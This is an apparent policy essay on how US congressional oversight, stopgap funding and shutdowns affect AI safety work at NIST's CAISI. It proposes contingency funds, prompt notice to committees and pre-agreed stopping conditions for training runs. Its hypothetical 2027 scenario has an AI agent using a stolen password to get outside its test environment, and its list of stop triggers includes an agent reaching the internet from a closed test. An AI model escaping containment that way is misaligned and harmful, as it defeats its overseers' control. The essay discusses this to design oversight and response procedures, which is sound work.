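A shutdown is worse than a stopgap because the money stops altogether. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, lasted six weeks. It ended on November 12, when President Trump signed a law that funded most agencies until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025).

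NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees, about a third, at work during the government shutdown (Friedman, *Shutdown plans*, 2025). Its parent department expected most of the agency's research to stop. The plan allowed CAISI to continue some activities that did not depend on annual appropriations, according to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025). It is unclear how much testing CAISI did during those weeks.

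The administration also used the shutdown to dismiss staff. NIST lost fewer than 40 people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which also reported that a judge had temporarily blocked firings at the Commerce Department. In total, NIST has lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). With losses that large, the agency would be slow to answer technical requests even if Congress passed every budget on time.

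The White House has caused CAISI more trouble than congressional questions have. In April 2026 it forced out CAISI's new director within days of his arrival. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They stopped all public reports, though they may have had good security reasons to hold back some results.

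CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. In this case, the legislators scrutinizing the center were pressing for technical work to be released, and the obstruction came from the executive branch.

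### Reports that take engineers' time

Congress also asks agencies for many reports and briefings. The spending package it passed in February 2026 set several deadlines on AI alone, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026).

| Who must report | On what | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Communications Commission | Illegal robocalls made with AI | 60 days |
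| Defense Department | Joint technology work with Australia and Britain, including AI | 90 days, then quarterly until September 2027 |
| Small Business Administration | Its software, AI and cybersecurity projects | 180 days |
| White House budget office | Progress on preparing agencies' data for AI | 180 days |
| Treasury | AI in sanctions and money-laundering work | 270 days |

There seem to be few good studies of how much reporting to legislators takes engineers away from technical work. Many Pentagon reports to Congress include an estimate of what they cost to prepare, but the estimate doesn't show whether an engineer put off a security fix to write the report.

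GAO reported that the F-35 fighter program's financial managers spend about 20% of their time adjusting its budget to cope with stopgap funding. That figure covers work caused by late budgets, and it counts finance staff rather than engineers, so it doesn't measure the burden of congressional oversight.

Suppose each quarterly report takes two people two weeks, or 80 working days a year. If everyone works 230 days a year, a team of 100 would lose about 0.3% of its time and a team of five about 7%. Small teams therefore have more reason to complain, and Congress could help them by accepting the incident logs and test results they already produce instead of asking for a separate document.

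The requests in the table are mostly about how agencies use AI. They contain no instructions to engineers on how to build a model or when to stop one, so they show little sign of legislators trying to manage technical work.

### The case against scrutiny

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping politicians at a distance.

Developers worry about leaks. A committee can publish documents that a company wanted to keep secret, as a British committee did with Facebook's in 2018. Publishing a flaw that engineers have not yet fixed would be more dangerous than publishing an embarrassing email. But there doesn't seem to be a public case of a legislature leaking an AI developer's weights or an unfixed flaw, and legislators seldom need to see either. Secrecy from Congress is also a poor defense against espionage. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from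 most of Congress.

Inquiries also take up the time of the people who know most about an incident, which is a good reason not to demand a full written account on the first day. Congressional inquiries in 2026 were much slower than that. Greg Casar's group wrote to OpenAI almost a month after the Hugging Face attack, and Josh Hawley wrote almost a month after Casar's group did, so neither letter could have distracted the engineers who were trying to contain the attack.

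A more serious worry is that members will write conditions for publicity, because they react to whatever is in the news. The Super Collider's Christmas parties got attention that should have gone to its lack of cost controls. A similar scandal at an AI developer could lead Congress to ban one kind of model or test when the fault was in how the developer stored its passwords. Requiring a technical account of the fault before a vote would make that mistake less likely.

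Congress is now considering a technical request for air traffic control. After technical problems halted flights nationwide in November 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul the system. Senior members of both parties wanted a detailed briefing on the cause before approving the money, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

Waiting for a briefing on the cause of a problem seems right when the project to fix it will take years. Finding the cause would add only a few weeks and might keep Congress from paying to fix the wrong thing. But it would be foolish to delay an urgent repair for the same briefing. Agencies therefore have good reason to request urgent repairs and long projects separately, and members should be suspicious when an official attaches a huge program to a small emergency.

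At worst, legislators could overrule engineers on a technical question. When this has happened, the legislators have often wanted to go faster, as when Senator Brien McMahon pressed for the hydrogen bomb. An AI committee anxious about China might push a public project to keep training a model when the project's security staff wanted to stop.

Legislators can also protect technical staff. MeriTalk reported that Congress rejected the cuts the administration wanted at NIST for 2026 and restricted agencies from cutting more than 5% of a program's employees or funding. The limits did not undo NIST's earlier losses.

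### Pressure inside the company

If legislators did not oversee the work, engineers would still have to persuade managers, who have schedules and customers to consider. For example, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

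The presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident concluded that the company had changed its position to accommodate a major customer, NASA. A House committee found that pressure for more flights had also contributed, and accepted that Congress had helped create that pressure. The accident is thus evidence against trusting commercial judgment alone, but it also suggests that legislators can make a project less safe by demanding that it meet its deadlines.

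AI companies face similar pressures, because a developer that halts a large training run loses expensive computing time and may fall behind a rival. Managers may still act on engineers' warnings, but outsiders can't assume they will just because no politician is interfering.

Companies can also be slow to report, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon did not blame political scrutiny for that delay. Fear of bad publicity might still have contributed, which is one argument for Australia's proposal to bar regulators from using a company's mandatory reports to penalize it.

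Employees could warn legislators themselves, but Mikita Balesni's account of frightened former colleagues at OpenAI suggests that some would not. A committee that relies on employees to come forward will learn about some failures late and never learn about others.

The developers are right that a committee should not approve each technical decision, but the record offers much less support for keeping committees from reviewing those decisions afterwards.

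### Acting first and reporting afterwards

Congress already has several ways to let officials move quickly and still find out what they did.

A contingency fund is money that Congress provides in advance for emergencies. With this fund, a project can buy urgently needed equipment the same day, without taking money from another program. Managers may be tempted to use the fund for ordinary cost overruns, so the law should limit it to listed purposes, such as containing a security breach, and require a report each time they draw on it.

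Multi-year money also lets work continue when the annual budget is late. Officials at the three civilian agencies GAO studied in 2022 said this flexibility had helped them manage, according to FEDmanager's *GAO Reports Continuing Resolutions Cause Administrative Burdens, Stunted Services*. During the 2025 shutdown, most research inside federal agencies stopped, but outside scientists could keep working on their existing federal grants (Zhang, *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory had enough money to keep operating in late October, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 27 2025* (2025).

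Money already in hand eventually runs out, and the nuclear weapons agency could pay its contractors only until the end of that month. Longer funding periods also give appropriators fewer chances to change a bad plan. Funding security staff and computing for two years at a time seems a sensible compromise, with a yearly hearing that doesn't affect whether the staff get paid.

Congress can also let officials act first and report within days. The current stopgap funding law lets the Energy Department fund certain nuclear weapons projects despite the bar on new work, for example to avoid cancelling a contract for better electrical equipment at Los Alamos. The department and the White House budget office must notify the appropriations committees within three days of each use of this authority.

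The best model for an AI emergency is probably to let officials act without waiting and require them to notify the committees promptly. The Constitution prevents Congress from giving a committee a veto, so Congress can require little more than this notice. However, officials may describe an ordinary purchase as an emergency, so auditors should check a sample of the notices.

Pre-agreed stopping conditions would help with requests that need an answer within hours. Before a run begins, the project writes down which events will stop the run and who can give the order. American stock exchanges similarly pause trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, as they did on four days in March 2020, without anyone first having to argue for a pause.

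A 7% fall is much easier to recognize than dangerous behavior by a model. An AI project could still list fairly clear events that would stop a run, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test or a monitoring system failing for ten minutes. Staff would also need the power to stop a run for reasons not on the list. If the list is too sensitive, it will cause many needless stops, and managers will start looking for ways around it.

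Giving only a small group of members access to secrets is the least convincing remedy on its own. For especially sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to eight members: the leaders of the two chambers and of their intelligence committees. This is quick and reduces the risk of a leak.

But those members may not be able to judge what they hear. After a secret briefing on a National Security Agency surveillance program in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without his staff he could not fully evaluate the program, "much less endorse" it. Roosevelt's officials had put Rayburn and his colleagues in much the same position in 1944. A small group for AI should include at least one technical adviser who works for Congress, and should report what it learns to the full committees within a fixed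 time.

### A halt and $3 million on the same day

Suppose the Commerce Department is training a large model at a public computing center. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, February 9, 2027, the security team discovers that an AI agent has used a stolen password to enter a system outside its test environment. The team asks the project's director to halt the run and to move $3 million from another program that day to pay for monitoring equipment and outside investigators.

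The director can halt the run without asking Congress. Moving the $3 million is harder, because the department must normally notify the appropriators 30 days before it transfers more than $500,000 between programs. It could transfer a smaller sum immediately, but splitting the $3 million into six transfers would defeat the purpose of the rule.

| Decision | Under the usual rules | With the remedies in place |
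| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt the run | When the director agrees | At once, because the stolen password is on the list of stopping conditions |
| Commit the $3 million | March 11, if the notice goes out that day | February 9, from a contingency fund |
| Tell Congress | February 9, in the notice about the money | By February 12, in a notice covering the halt and the money |
| Brief a small group of members | No fixed date | By the evening of February 9, with a technical adviser present |
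| Restart the run | When the director agrees | When an outside evaluator has checked the fix and the director agrees |

Waiting for the money could cost more than the equipment. If the run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, halting it costs $480,000 a day. If the project can't restart safely without the equipment, a 30-day wait would cost $14.4 million. Managers could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but they would still be under pressure to restart early or to persuade themselves that the old monitoring was good enough.

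If Congress had given the project a $5 million contingency fund that stayed available for two years, the director could have signed the contracts on Tuesday afternoon, even during stopgap funding or a government shutdown. The fund should cover only protective work, and the director should not be able to use it to buy more chips by labeling them a security measure.

The notice on Friday, February 12, could be a single page covering what the agent did, who stopped the run and when, how much money the project had committed, and what the staff still did not know. It should go to the appropriators and the committee that oversees the project, with any unfixed flaw described in a classified annex. The engineers could then have 30 days to write the full account, and the evaluator could send its findings to Congress separately.

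Members of Congress should not vote on the restart, because they would be slow and few could judge the repair. If the director ordered the restart against the evaluator's advice, members should learn of it within a day and could call the director in to explain. In a private project, the company would make the same decisions with its own money, and Congress would get a similar notice only if it passed a law requiring one.

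The alarm might also be false. An engineer might have given the agent the password and forgotten to record it, and a halt from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. would have cost $240,000 for nothing. If members ridiculed the security team at a televised hearing, the next team would probably wait longer before stopping a run. Members would learn more by asking how many alarms the project had that year, how many were real, and how long staff took to act on each.
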